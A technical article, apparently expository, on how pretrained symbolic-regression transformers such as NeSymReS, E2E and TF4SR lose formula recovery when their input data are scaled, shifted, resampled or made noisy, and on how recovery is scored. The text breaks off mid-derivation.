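# Measuring how pretrained models degrade under input scaling, input shifting, changed sampling and noisy targets

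## Pretrained models that take a dataset as input, and four ways to disturb it

Symbolic regression finds a formula that explains given input-output pairs. From the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), for example, a symbolic regression program should return y = x². Ordinary regression only adjusts the coefficients of a form the analyst has already chosen, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression has to find the form as well. If the formula is correct and does not merely pass near the points, a scientist can read it, compare it with theory and use it outside the range of the measurements.

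Since 2021, several groups have trained neural networks that take a whole dataset as input and output a formula. These networks are fast, but they can fail on a problem as easy as y = x² when the values of x cover a range not seen in training. Testers can measure how badly the networks fail under each kind of change by disturbing the dataset in increasing amounts and counting how often they still return the right formula.

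### From searching to pretraining

Finding the right formula is hard because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the length of the expression, as Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales*, and numerical constants make the search harder. Programs have searched for formulas since the 1970s and 1980s. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, traces this work from BACON, which found simple physical laws in idealized data, to genetic programming, the dominant approach since. A genetic program keeps a population of candidate formulas, tests them on the data, alters and recombines the ones that fit best, and repeats the process. Cranmer's program, PySR, evolves several populations side by side, moves formulas between them, and periodically simplifies the formulas and tunes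 their constants.

A search of this kind starts from scratch on every new dataset, so it gets no faster however many laws it has already found. Biggio and colleagues were the first to use large-scale pretraining to avoid this. They pretrained a transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, on randomly generated formulas so that it could then produce a formula from a set of points without a new search.

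To create one pretraining example for their model, NeSymReS, the generator picks a skeleton, a formula with placeholders for its constants, from a stock of 10 million, say c·sin(c·x). It draws each constant uniformly between 1 and 5, say 3 and 2. It then draws two endpoints between −10 and 10, say −4 and 6, samples input points uniformly between them, and computes the outputs from 3 sin(2x), so an input of 1 gives 2.73 and an input of 5 gives −1.63. The network receives these pairs and is trained to output the skeleton as a sequence of symbols, or tokens, with each operator before its arguments: mul, c, sin, mul, c, x. The network's encoder compresses the points into a summary of fixed size. Its decoder assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the summary and the tokens so far, and training raises the probability of the correct ones. Training stops after about 225 million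 distinct equations, and the weights then stay fixed.

The user supplies points from an unknown formula. The decoder proposes up to 32 likely skeletons, and a standard numerical optimizer fits each one's constants to the points. NeSymReS returns the candidate with the smallest error after adding a tiny penalty for length. If the points come from 3 sin(2x), a successful run returns that formula. Fitting the constants will seldom recover the formula if the right skeleton is not among the candidates.

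Later models represent constants differently. E2E (Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2022, *End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers*) has tokens for the constants too. It turns cos(2.4242x) into cos, mul, +, 2424, E-3, x, where the three tokens before the x stand for a sign, four digits and a power of ten. *SymFormer* (Vastl, Kulhánek and colleagues, 2022) outputs a numerical value alongside each constant's symbol. TF4SR (Lalande, Matsubara and colleagues, 2023, *A Transformer Model for Symbolic Regression towards Scientific Discovery*) goes back to placeholders. Both SymFormer and TF4SR have a single token for squaring, so x² is about as short as an interesting formula can be in their vocabularies. This makes it a good test case, because the complexity of the answer can't explain a failure.

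Pretraining takes a lot of compute, but it is done only once, and the model then needs much less for each new problem. SymFormer took roughly 33 hours to train on eight large graphics processors. It then averaged 53 seconds per problem on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 327 seconds for a competing method that starts a new search for each problem. Work on such models continues, for instance in *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (2026).

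### What the models trained on

The word "training" can be confusing here. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recovering known equations, separates three stages: pretraining produces a model from synthetic problems, training produces a formula from one dataset, and inference applies that formula to new inputs. Under these definitions, the points a user gives a pretrained transformer are "training data", even though they don't change its weights. Clearer names are "problem data" for these points and "pretraining data" for the synthetic problems used to learn the weights.

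*Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports the central tests of how these models fail. It describes a pretraining distribution by its set of expressions, its input domain, and the sampling distribution over that domain. The models differ in all three. Outsiders can test the last two more easily because the developers state their sampling rules but don't publish their exact lists of formulas.

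| Model | Pretraining domain of each variable | Rule for drawing inputs | Most variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | −10 to 10 | random sub-interval, then uniform within it | 3 |
| E2E | no strict limit; over 99% of points between −3 and 3 | random mixture of Gaussian and uniform clusters, then standardized | 10 |
| TF4SR | 0.1 to 10 | log-uniform | 6 |
| SymFormer | −5 to 5 | uniform | 2 |

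The pretraining domain alone is a poor guide to which datasets resemble a model's pretraining data. NeSymReS draws the two endpoints of its input range at random between −10 and 10, so they lie 6.7 apart on average, and a dataset that evenly fills the whole domain is untypical. TF4SR's log-uniform sampling gives the same share of points to any two intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so half its inputs lie between 0.1 and 1 and half between 1 and 10. None are negative. When a formula such as log x is undefined on part of the range, SymFormer's generator tries only positive inputs, then only negative ones.

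E2E is a special case because it also standardizes the problem data, subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and afterwards rewrites the returned formula in the original units. Kamienny and colleagues added this step because earlier networks were known to fail on inputs outside their pretraining range. Lalande and colleagues handled the same difficulty by hand when they tested TF4SR on a benchmark of physics formulas, first bringing the inputs into the range from 0.1 to 10. Their published scores are therefore for data that had already been adjusted to suit the model.

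Two more programs complete the usual line-up. *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2023) introduces TPSR, which adds a search to E2E. As the decoder builds a formula token by token, the search completes promising partial formulas, scores the results for fit and brevity, and uses the scores to guide the choice of the next token. The suggestions still come from E2E's weights, so TPSR inherits E2E's pretraining distribution.

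PySR is not pretrained, so its inputs cannot fall outside a pretraining domain. This makes it a useful control, because if a change to the data makes the transformers fail but not PySR, the data have probably not become harder in themselves. Voigt and colleagues found that PySR's recovery rate, the share of attempts that return a formula equivalent to the true one, stayed fairly steady wherever they sampled the inputs. The control is imperfect, though, because a genetic search favors formulas that fit the data closely, and how closely a formula fits depends on where the points lie. Kahlmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with two search programs whose success on exp(x) − x³ varies as the sampling interval moves along the axis.

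### In-context regression, where the failure can be derived

With a large symbolic regression model one can only observe failures. A simpler relative allows a calculation. In in-context regression the model receives example pairs and one further input, and predicts the output for that input, with no change to its weights and no formula returned. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers in this way on random linear functions of 20 variables and came close to the accuracy of least squares, the optimal method for the task. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, then worked out what a stripped-down transformer, with a single attention layer and no softmax, converges to. For one variable and many examples their result amounts to

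prediction = x_query · mean(xᵢyᵢ) / λ,

where λ is the variance of the inputs in pretraining. Least squares has the same form, except that it divides by the mean of xᵢ² in the problem data. The transformer divides by a constant that training has fixed in its weights. On familiar data the two numbers agree. Double all the inputs of y = wx, with the outputs following, and the mean of xᵢyᵢ grows fourfold while λ stays put, so the prediction is four times too large. Least squares would still be exact.

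This proof about a toy model shows how a model can match a correct algorithm throughout its pretraining distribution and still implement a different one. It does not show that NeSymReS fails for the same reason.

### Four perturbations of y = x²

Voigt and colleagues disturb the problem data in four ways. Take y = x² with inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10.

- Input scaling multiplies every input by a number: the inputs now run from −20 to 20.
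- Input shifting adds a number to every input: they now run from 0 to 20.
- Changed sampling keeps the range but crowds the points: most of them now lie between 5 and 10.
- Noisy targets leave the inputs alone and add random errors to the outputs: (3, 9) becomes (3, 9.4).

A magnitude, written ε, sets how strong the perturbation is, and a perturbation sweep repeats the test over a series of magnitudes.

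For the first two perturbations, this description leaves open what happens to an output when its input moves. Suppose the function is y = x² and the tester doubles the inputs. With re-evaluated targets, the tester recomputes each output from the same function, so the point (1, 1) becomes (2, 4), which still lies on y = x². With kept targets, each output stays the same, so (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) and (3, 9) becomes (6, 9). All the moved points then lie on a different function, y = x²/4.

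Both cases are common in practice. A scientist who measures the same law over a wider range of x produces re-evaluated targets. A scientist who switches the unit of x from metres to centimetres produces kept targets, because the inputs become a hundred times larger while the outputs stay the same. The correct formula then changes from y = x² to y = x²/10,000.

The choice also determines which answer a scorer should accept. For x², it does not matter under scaling, because the usual test of recovery ignores a constant factor and treats x²/4 and x² as the same formula. Under shifting, however, adding 1 to every input while keeping the outputs puts the points on (x − 1)². A model that returns this formula has solved the problem it was given, but a scorer that compares answers with x² would mark it wrong. Voigt and colleagues write out how the inputs move and speak of scaling and shifting the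 input domain, which suggests that they recomputed the targets, but they do not state this in their definitions. Anyone who repeats the experiment should state whether they recomputed the targets.

### Covariate shift and a change of function

Statisticians call the two cases covariate shift and concept drift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes while the distribution of the output at a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. Concept drift is the reverse. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift* (2025) gives both definitions.

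Doubling the inputs and re-evaluating the targets is covariate shift, because the inputs spread out but the output at x = 2 is still 4. If the original targets are kept, the output at x = 2 changes from 4 to 1, so both the function and the input distribution have changed, and a drop in recovery does not by itself show which change caused it. Changed sampling is a purer form of covariate shift, since even the range of the inputs stays the same. Noisy targets leave P(x) alone and change P(y|x) from a single value to a spread around x², although the formula to recover is still x².

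Changing the function usually damages an ordinary regression model, which has learned one function, more than changing the inputs does. This need not be true of a model that takes datasets as input, because it was pretrained on functions that changed from one problem to the next. Garg and colleagues tested a transformer on linear functions, tripling either the weights, which changes the function, or the inputs, which changes their range. Both operations triple the outputs. With 40 example pairs, the transformer's error was 0.0006 on undisturbed data, 0.028 with tripled weights and 0.58 with tripled inputs.

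The distinction depends on knowing the function. If the old and new inputs cover different ranges, say −10 to 10 and then 20 to 40, they share no input at which to compare the outputs before and after. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in P(y|x) is ill-defined in this situation. A tester who generates the data from y = x² can settle the matter by stating whether the targets were recomputed. A user with field measurements from a new range cannot tell from the data alone whether the old function still holds there.

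## What counts as recovering a formula, and why accuracy cannot stand in for it

A tester who generates data from y = x² knows the right answer but still needs a rule for recognizing it, because a model may write it as x·x or return 0.9998x². Most testers take their rule from SRBench, the public benchmark on which La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021), in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, compared 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine-learning methods. Call the true formula f and the returned formula g. Then g recovers f if g does not itself reduce to a constant and

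f(x) − g(x) = a, or f(x) / g(x) = b with b ≠ 0,

for some constants a and b. SymPy, a free computer algebra program, simplifies the difference and the ratio, and the scorer looks whether any x remains.

The table applies the rule to four possible answers when the truth is x². It also gives R², the usual measure of accuracy. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the true outputs from their mean. A perfect formula scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and there is no lower limit. The R² values are for inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10.

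| Returned formula g | x² − g | x² / g | Recovered? | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + 3 | −3 | varies with x | yes | 0.990 |
| 2x² | −x² | 1/2 | yes | −1.25 |
| 2x² + 3 | −x² − 3 | varies with x | no | −1.49 |
| (x + 0.001)² | −0.002x − 0.000001 | varies with x | no | 0.99999985 |

Accuracy does not determine whether a formula counts as recovered. If the true formula is x², then 2x² passes even though it gives 200 instead of 100 at x = 10. The formula (x + 0.001)² fails even though it is never off by more than about 0.02. The test allows either a constant factor or an added constant, but not both, so 2x² and x² + 3 pass while 2x² + 3 fails.

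This cutoff is mostly a matter of algebraic convenience. A constant that multiplies the whole formula, or is added to it, drops out of a ratio or a difference, but a constant inside the formula does not. A recovered formula can still be inaccurate, as 2x² shows, although Voigt and colleagues write that it has perfect accuracy by definition. Such cases should be rare, since most programs fit these outer constants to the data.

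SRBench's code is also looser than its written definition. In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2024) point out that the code ignores terms with coefficients below 0.0001 in absolute value, so x² + 0.00005x counts as recovering x². This cutoff is harmless when the true coefficients are of ordinary size, but it would delete a law containing Boltzmann's constant, which is about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ in SI units.

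### Errors that x² cannot reveal

Allowing a constant factor also lets a model pass with the wrong input scale when the true formula is a pure power. Suppose the model returns the formula with sx in place of x. If the truth is x², the answer is (sx)² = s²x². The ratio of the truth to the answer is 1/s², a constant, so the answer passes for any nonzero s. If the truth is (x + 1)², the same mistake gives s²x² + 2sx + 1, and neither the difference nor the ratio is constant unless s = 1.

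Some errors are also hard to detect in other simple functions. A scale error inside a logarithm becomes an added constant, because log(sx) = log s + log x. An offset error inside an exponential becomes a constant factor, because exp(x + a) = exp(a)·exp(x).

| True formula | Returned with sx for x | Returned with x + a for x |
|---|---|---|
| x² | passes | fails |
| log x | passes | fails |
| exp(x) | fails | passes |
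| x | passes | passes |
| (x + 1)² | fails | fails |

Products such as F = qE, which are common in physics benchmarks, behave like x² under scaling. Voigt and colleagues ran their four perturbations only on x², so their scaling test is lenient in a way that their shifting test is not. Repeating the scaling test on (x + 1)² would show how much this leniency matters.

### Checking equivalence by algebra and by numbers

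No program can decide in every case whether two formulas are equivalent, so SymPy will sometimes fail to simplify a difference that really is constant. The scorer then marks a correct answer as wrong. Martinek (2025), in *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, lists equivalent pairs that the SRBench check missed. In one, ab/(c(d² − e²)) and ab/(c(d − e)(d + e)) differ only by an elementary factorization. In another, 0.39894·exp(−x²/2) is written as 0.39894·0.60653^(x²), where 0.60653 is exp(−1/2) to five digits. When a program fits that number to data, the two formulas are no longer exactly equal, but the difference has no scientific importance.

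Martinek's remedy is a list of acceptable forms for each problem. A candidate formula must first match the test data almost exactly. SymPy then simplifies it, the scorer rounds its constants to five digits, and the result must appear on the list. A human reviews unlisted forms and may add them for later runs if they are equivalent to the reference and at most 20% longer. With this method, the recovery rate of SymbolicRegression.jl, the engine underneath PySR, rose from the 26.7% that Matsubara and colleagues reported to 44.7% on the same physics problems. Better recognition of equivalent forms accounts for only part of the gain, because Martinek also capped formula length for each problem at 50% above the true length and counted a success if any formula on the program's running shortlist matched.

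In ERBench, Kahlmeyer and colleagues avoid most of the algebra by evaluating both formulas at 1,000 random points, with every variable between −100 and 100. They accept the answer if either the difference or the ratio between the two formulas' values barely varies across the points. To validate this check, they expanded and factored known physics formulas to get equivalent forms, and replaced one variable x with x + 1 to get wrong ones. The algebraic and numerical checks both classified every pair correctly. The algebraic check took 2.55 seconds on average and the numerical check took 0.03 seconds, and ERBench now uses only the numerical one.

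Replacing x with x + 1 is a large error, though, so the validation is little evidence of how the check handles near misses. For (x + 0.001)² against x², the standard deviation of the differences at such points is about 0.12, but that of the ratios is typically only around 0.001, so a check with a loose tolerance would accept the formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues also hold that the numerical check never rejects a correct answer, which is true in exact arithmetic but not in double precision. In double precision, adding 3 to exp(x) no longer changes the stored number once x exceeds about 38. If the tester evaluates the two formulas separately, exp(x) + 3 appears to differ from exp(x) by 3 at some points and by 0 at others, so the check rejects it. A tester should state the tolerance and the range of the check points, and inspect by hand any answers on which the two checks disagree.

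### Partial credit

A yes-or-no score gives a formula with one wrong operator the same mark as one that is entirely wrong. Two common measures of partial success compare the predicted and true formulas as trees, in which each operator sits above its arguments.

The Jaccard index is the number of distinct subexpressions the two formulas share, divided by the number that occur in either. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of (x + y)·z as the truth and (x + y) + z as the answer. The formulas share x, y, z and x + y. The only subexpression unique to each is the whole formula, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67. An index of 1 means the formulas are the same.

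Tree edit distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and renamings that turns one tree into the other. In the same example, the distance is 1, because renaming multiplication to addition is enough. Kahlmeyer and colleagues divide by the total number of nodes in both trees, which gives 1/10. Matsubara and colleagues divide by the number of nodes in the true tree only and cap the result at 1, which gives 1/5. Papers that report a normalized distance therefore have to state which normalization they used.

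The Jaccard index depends heavily on where the error is, because an error low in the tree changes every subexpression above it. If the true formula is x·sin(x) and the answer is x·cos(x), renaming one node again corrects the tree, but the formulas share only x out of five distinct subexpressions, so the index drops to 0.2.

Matsubara and colleagues asked 23 people who held or were studying for doctorates to rate, from 1 to 5, how close returned formulas were to the true ones. The ratings had almost no correlation with R² (0.005) and a moderate one with normalized edit distance (−0.42, negative as expected). On all 24 problems, the method with the best formula by R² differed from the method with the best formula by edit distance, so the study shows which measure to trust when the two conflict but doesn't measure how often that happens.

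Neither measure can replace recovery, because a short wrong formula can score well on both. On ERBench, linear regression recovered no formulas but had a Jaccard index of 0.25, close to the 0.28 of DSR, a reinforcement learning method, and above the 0.17 of E2E.

### Recovery inside and outside the pretraining domain

Voigt and colleagues measured both recovery and R² on the 144 SRBench formulas with known answers. For each formula, they drew 255 points uniformly from a cube (an interval of the same length for every variable). They first used the model's whole pretraining domain as the cube, then a random smaller cube inside it, and then a random cube outside it. The outside cubes had sides between 1 and 200 and locations chosen between −100 and 100, and they discarded any that overlapped the pretraining domain. The R² values below are for new test points from the same cube as the problem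 data.

| Program | Recovery: whole domain | Smaller cube | Outside | R²: whole domain | Smaller cube | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| SymFormer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| TF4SR | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| E2E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| TPSR | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
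| PySR | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

NeSymReS loses almost nine tenths of its recoveries when the data move outside its pretraining domain. TPSR loses more than four fifths, and PySR loses about one ninth. All three settings use the same formulas, so harder formulas cannot explain the large losses. The outside data are also unlikely to be much less informative, because PySR's recovery rate falls only slightly.

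Scores inside the domain are low partly because SRBench includes formulas with up to ten variables, while NeSymReS handles at most three and SymFormer two. Among formulas within its limit, NeSymReS recovered a fraction of 0.62, 0.49 and 0.08 in the three settings, and SymFormer recovered 0.52, 0.24 and 0.00. The models do much better inside the domain than the overall figures suggest, but their recovery drops just as steeply outside it. Longer formulas also lower the scores. With data from the whole domain, NeSymReS and TPSR recovered nearly 80% of formulas with up to four operators, around 40% of those with five to eight, and almost none of the longer ones.

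Even inside its domain, TF4SR was pretrained on inputs from a log-uniform distribution but tested on inputs from a uniform one, and Voigt and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is the main reason for its score of 0.04. A cube is outside the domain if any one of its variables is, so in a three-variable problem the other two may still have familiar values. The score of 0.04 for NeSymReS outside its domain therefore averages over mild and severe shifts, and over changes of location and width. It shows that the model fails outside its domain, but not how far outside, or in which respect, the data must be before it fails.

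A model may also recover a formula by recognizing it from pretraining rather than working it out. Voigt and colleagues trained their own transformer so that they could check which of the formulas it recovered had been in its pretraining data. About 51% of the physics formulas in their test set had occurred in pretraining, but these made up 82.6% of the formulas the model recovered. The other 17.4% had not occurred in pretraining. Even when a formula had occurred, the data points were almost certainly new, so the model still had to recognize the formula from them.

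R² can rise while recovery falls in the same runs. When the data move from the whole domain to the outside cubes, PySR's recovery falls from 0.45 to 0.40 but its R² rises from 0.65 to 0.79, so a tester who looked only at R² would conclude that moving the data had helped. The R² of plain linear regression also rises, from 0.11 to 0.33, which suggests that many of the functions are easier to approximate over the outside cubes, perhaps because they are closer to linear there.

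Ranking the programs by R² can also put them in the wrong order. TPSR has a higher R² than PySR on the whole domain but recovers fewer formulas. E2E's overall lead in R² over NeSymReS comes in large part from formulas with too many variables for NeSymReS. On formulas within NeSymReS's three-variable limit, NeSymReS has the higher R² on the whole domain, at 0.80 against 0.73. On outside data, E2E has the higher R², at 0.66 against 0.32, but NeSymReS recovers 8% of these formulas and E2E recovers none.

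R² is a stricter test when it is computed beyond the range of the problem data, because a formula that merely fits the points should go wrong there. When the problem data are drawn from the whole domain, this stricter test lowers E2E's average R² over all formulas from 0.56 to 0.39, and NeSymReS's only from 0.39 to 0.37. But E2E still averages 0.39 even though it found no correct formulas.

### How E2E fits data without recovering the formula

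E2E's formulas average 20 operators, against about 4 for NeSymReS and 7 for PySR. Voigt and colleagues attribute the length partly to standardization, because converting a formula back to the original units adds constants. In one of their examples, the correct formula is F = qE, the force on a charge. E2E returned 0.998qE when given data from its pretraining domain, which as printed would count as a recovery. It returned 1.01qE + 0.002q⁴ + 0.002E³ with data from a smaller cube, and 1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E with data from outside the domain. These two longer formulas fit the data closely but don't count as recoveries. A physicist might still find the right law by dropping their small terms, so E2E's recovery rate of zero understates how much a user could learn from its output.

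The pattern holds in other tests, however. Matsubara and colleagues regenerated 120 physics problems with realistic ranges and constants, and also found that E2E recovered no formulas, although it reached an R² above 0.999 on 26.7% of the easy problems and 14% of the hard ones. They then added columns of random numbers unrelated to the output. Every E2E formula that still had an R² above 0.999 used at least one of these columns.

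Voigt and colleagues tested how well a formula can fit data through flexibility alone. They ran E2E on one randomly chosen physics formula, kept the skeleton of E2E's answer and discarded the constants. They then refitted the skeleton's constants to every other physics formula with the same number of variables. They also fitted polynomials to the same data for comparison. The table gives the average R², with the number of adjustable constants in brackets.

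| Fitted form | 2 variables | 3 variables | 4 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed E2E skeleton | 0.989 (12) | 0.736 (18) | 0.679 (12) |
| Linear | 0.855 (3) | 0.679 (4) | 0.656 (5) |
| Quadratic | 0.981 (6) | 0.882 (10) | 0.891 (15) |
| Cubic | 0.996 (10) | 0.929 (20) | 0.949 (35) |

With two variables, a skeleton that E2E had produced for a different law fits these laws almost perfectly. A high R² on two-variable laws is therefore no evidence that E2E has identified the law, and even a quadratic with half as many constants does nearly as well. The results for three and four variables do not support Voigt and colleagues' stronger claim that the skeleton is a universal approximator. It fits those laws much worse than a quadratic does and, with four variables, barely better than a linear fit. E2E can also produce a new skeleton for each problem, so the test shows that a wrong formula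 can fit well but does not show that E2E ignores the structure of the data.

TPSR uses the same weights as E2E but adds a search that favors short formulas. It recovers 35% of the benchmark's formulas, while E2E recovers none. This suggests that E2E's weights can often produce the right formula, but E2E returns a longer one instead.

### The case for fit and brevity

Many users of symbolic regression have no true formula to recover. A table of house prices does not come from a law, so its owner needs only a short formula that predicts new prices well. In the current version of SRBench, which leans toward these users' needs, *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by accuracy, formula complexity and energy use.

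Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026), in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment*, build this goal into training. Their model, RASR, first learns to reproduce known formulas from synthetic data, as earlier transformers did. A second stage, reinforcement learning, does not use the known formulas. The model proposes 128 candidates for each dataset, an optimizer fits their constants on one part of the data, and the reward is higher for formulas that fit the other part better and have fewer nodes. Otte and colleagues argue that copying a reference formula symbol by symbol is a poor goal, because many formulas describe the same function and users care about fit and size. On the twelve datasets without known formulas in the new SRBench, RASR had the best average rank in R² of all 28 methods, with formulas of about 27 nodes. It is the first pretrained model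 to rank above the search programs on these datasets, which include real noise.

This is good evidence that pretrained models can serve users who want predictions, but it is not evidence about recovery. Otte and colleagues use that word for their results on problems with known laws, but they count a problem as solved when R² exceeds 0.999 on test data. By this measure, RASR solves 99.3% of one noise-free set and 78.9% of another. These figures are not comparable with the 0.31 of NeSymReS. In tests by Matsubara and colleagues, a hybrid program called uDSR passed the same threshold on every easy problem but recovered the formula in only half of them.

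The right goal depends on whether a law exists and whether the user intends to rely on it beyond the data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues mention x² and x² + log x, which are nearly indistinguishable at large x. If the truth is x² + log x and the inputs run from 20 to 40, x² alone has an R² of about 0.9999. Rewarding fit and brevity would favor dropping the logarithm, which is sensible for predicting y but a mistake if a physicist was looking for that term.

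## Input scaling

Input scaling multiplies every input by a positive number c. The inputs spread out when c is above 1 and move closer together when c is below 1. If the tester recomputes the targets from the scaled inputs, the outputs of y = x² are multiplied by c².

The formula x² is a clean test of scaling because (cx)² = c²x². The scaled points lie on the same parabola and differ from the old ones only in their units, so the data are as informative as before. Only pure powers have this property. In x(x + 1) = x² + x, the x term contributes about 0.1% of the output when x is near 1,000, and the x² term contributes about 0.1% when x is near 0.001. Scaling the inputs to such a formula can hide one of its terms, so missing that term does not necessarily indicate a weakness in the model.

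### Why the axis should be logarithmic

Suppose a tester sweeps c in equal steps from 0 to 10. Every multiplier that shrinks the inputs has to fit between 0 and 1, and the other nine tenths of the sweep enlarge them. Halving lies half a unit from the undisturbed data at c = 1, and doubling lies a whole unit away, although each undoes the other. A logarithmic magnitude treats them alike:

x = x_init · 10^ε, so that c = 10^ε.

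Here x_init is the original input, and at ε = 0 the data are unchanged. Doubling the input corresponds to raising ε by 0.30, halving it to lowering ε by 0.30, and switching from metres to centimetres to raising ε by 2. The multiplier is positive for every ε, so it can only change the scale of the data. A multiplier of zero would erase the data, and a negative one would mirror them.

### The formula printed for the scaling sweep

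Voigt and colleagues print a different rule in their supplement:

x = x_init · ε(b − a),

where a and b are the ends of the model's pretraining domain. They call ε = 0 the unperturbed case, but at ε = 0 this rule multiplies every input by zero. All the points collapse onto (0, 0), which x, x² and sin x fit equally well. The null point of the printed rule is really ε = 1/(b − a), which is 0.05 for NeSymReS and 0.1 for SymFormer.

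The mistake may come from the shifting rule, x = x_init + ε(b − a), which comes just before it. The factor b − a is useful in a shift because it expresses the move as a fraction of the domain's width, but in a product it makes the multiplier depend on the units, since a domain 20 metres wide is also 2,000 centimetres wide.

The published curves probably do not come from the printed rule, because Voigt and colleagues describe successful recovery around ε = 0, where that rule sets every input to zero. Two other rules would leave the inputs unchanged at ε = 0. The first makes the smallest change to the printed rule, adding 1 to the multiplier to give x_init · (1 + ε(b − a)). The second is the logarithmic rule that Voigt and colleagues use in a separate test on x(x + 1). The three rules give very different multipliers for the same ε.

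| Rule | c at ε = 0 | c at ε = 0.05, NeSymReS | c at ε = −0.5, TF4SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε(b − a), as printed | 0 | 1 | −4.95 |
| 1 + ε(b − a) | 1 | 2 | −3.95 |
| 10^ε | 1 | 1.12 | 0.32 |

Readers therefore cannot tell from the width of a peak how much scaling a model tolerates. If NeSymReS failed at ε = 0.05, its inputs would have doubled under the repaired rule but grown by 12% under the logarithmic one. The two linear rules also scale the models' inputs by different factors at the same ε. At ε = 0.5, the repaired rule multiplies NeSymReS's inputs by 11 and SymFormer's by 6, so NeSymReS would have the narrower peak even if both models tolerated the same multipliers.

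### Recovery of x² under scaling

Voigt and colleagues ran 50 trials at each magnitude and found that NeSymReS and SymFormer recover x² near the undisturbed case, but their recovery rates drop sharply with even slight scaling. TF4SR, by contrast, keeps a high recovery rate for positive ε.

When the models fail, they return the wrong form. The recovery test accepts any multiple of x², so a model that had only misjudged the scale of the inputs would have passed. Loss of information cannot explain the failures either, because the scaled points still determine the parabola.

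It is less clear how fragile NeSymReS is, because its peak may look sharp only because of the axis. NeSymReS was pretrained on random sub-intervals, so inputs halved to the range −5 to 5 are ordinary data for it. Its recovery on the benchmark formulas also fell only moderately in the smaller cubes. It should therefore hold up fairly well to the left of ε = 0 in a logarithmic sweep, at least for moderate shrinking.

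Under the repaired linear rule, even a model that tolerated almost any shrinking would show a sharp peak. The multiplier falls from 1 at ε = 0 to 0 at ε = −0.05 and −1 at ε = −0.1. Negative multipliers mirror the inputs, which makes no difference to x² on a symmetric range. The inputs therefore stay inside the pretraining domain only when ε is between −0.1 and 0. The described shape fits a linear rule better than the logarithmic one, though only the code behind the curves can confirm which rule was used.

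### TF4SR and logarithmic sampling

TF4SR's tolerance may come from its generator, which samples inputs evenly in log x between 0.1 and 10. On logarithmic axes, scaling shifts the inputs by ε and the outputs of x² by 2ε, so the scaled data lie further along the same line of slope 2. Doubling the inputs pushes only 15% of such a sample past 10, but it pushes half of a sample spread evenly in x out of NeSymReS's domain.

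Voigt and colleagues found that TF4SR tolerates scaling but is brittle under shifts, which supports this explanation. Scaling keeps the largest input 100 times the smallest, whereas adding 9.9, the width of the domain, moves the inputs to between 10 and 19.9, where the largest is only about twice the smallest.

However, a slide to the left is no larger than a slide to the right, so logarithmic sampling should make a model equally tolerant of shrinking and enlarging. Voigt and colleagues report high recovery only for positive ε. If they used the logarithmic rule, the explanation is at best incomplete. If they used a linear rule, the one-sided curve has a simpler cause. TF4SR was pretrained without negative inputs, and its inputs become negative when ε is below 0 under the printed rule or below −0.101 under the repaired one.

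The explanation also assumes that the sweep started from inputs spread evenly in log x. If Voigt and colleagues started from inputs spread evenly in x, as in their benchmark tests, about 91% of the points lay above 1, compared with half in pretraining. Moderate shrinking would then have made the inputs more like TF4SR's pretraining data, and enlarging would have made them less like it, the opposite of what the curve suggests. A direct test would start from log-uniform inputs, multiply them by 10^ε from ε = −1 to 1, and check whether recovery falls equally on both sides of ε = 0.

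The separate test on x(x + 1) does use 10^ε, combined with a shift, and averages 20 runs at each setting. This formula is also a stricter target, because a wrong input scale no longer cancels out in the scoring. TF4SR recovers it almost nowhere on the grid, so its recovery is too low to show any harm from scaling. SymFormer and E2E succeed only in what Voigt and colleagues call a very narrow corridor around zero shift, which suggests that both models tolerate some change of scale but hardly any shift. E2E's tolerance of scaling probably comes partly from standardization, which cancels c before the inputs reach the network. SymFormer's tolerance on x(x + 1) is hard to reconcile with its immediate collapse on the simpler x². This is a further sign that the sweep on x² took larger steps in c than its axis indicates.

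### An asymmetric profile from theory

For in-context regression, theory can predict how a model degrades across a whole range of input scales. The one-layer transformer that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analyzed makes predictions four times too large when the inputs double. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) study the same kind of model, but with the same layer applied L times. It uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally makes the attention weights add up to 1.

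Suppose that in pretraining every input variable has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, which is called unit covariance, and that each problem comes with a very large number of noise-free examples. In one variable the task is to estimate w in y = wx. The model in effect starts from an estimate of zero, and each layer improves it by one step of gradient descent:

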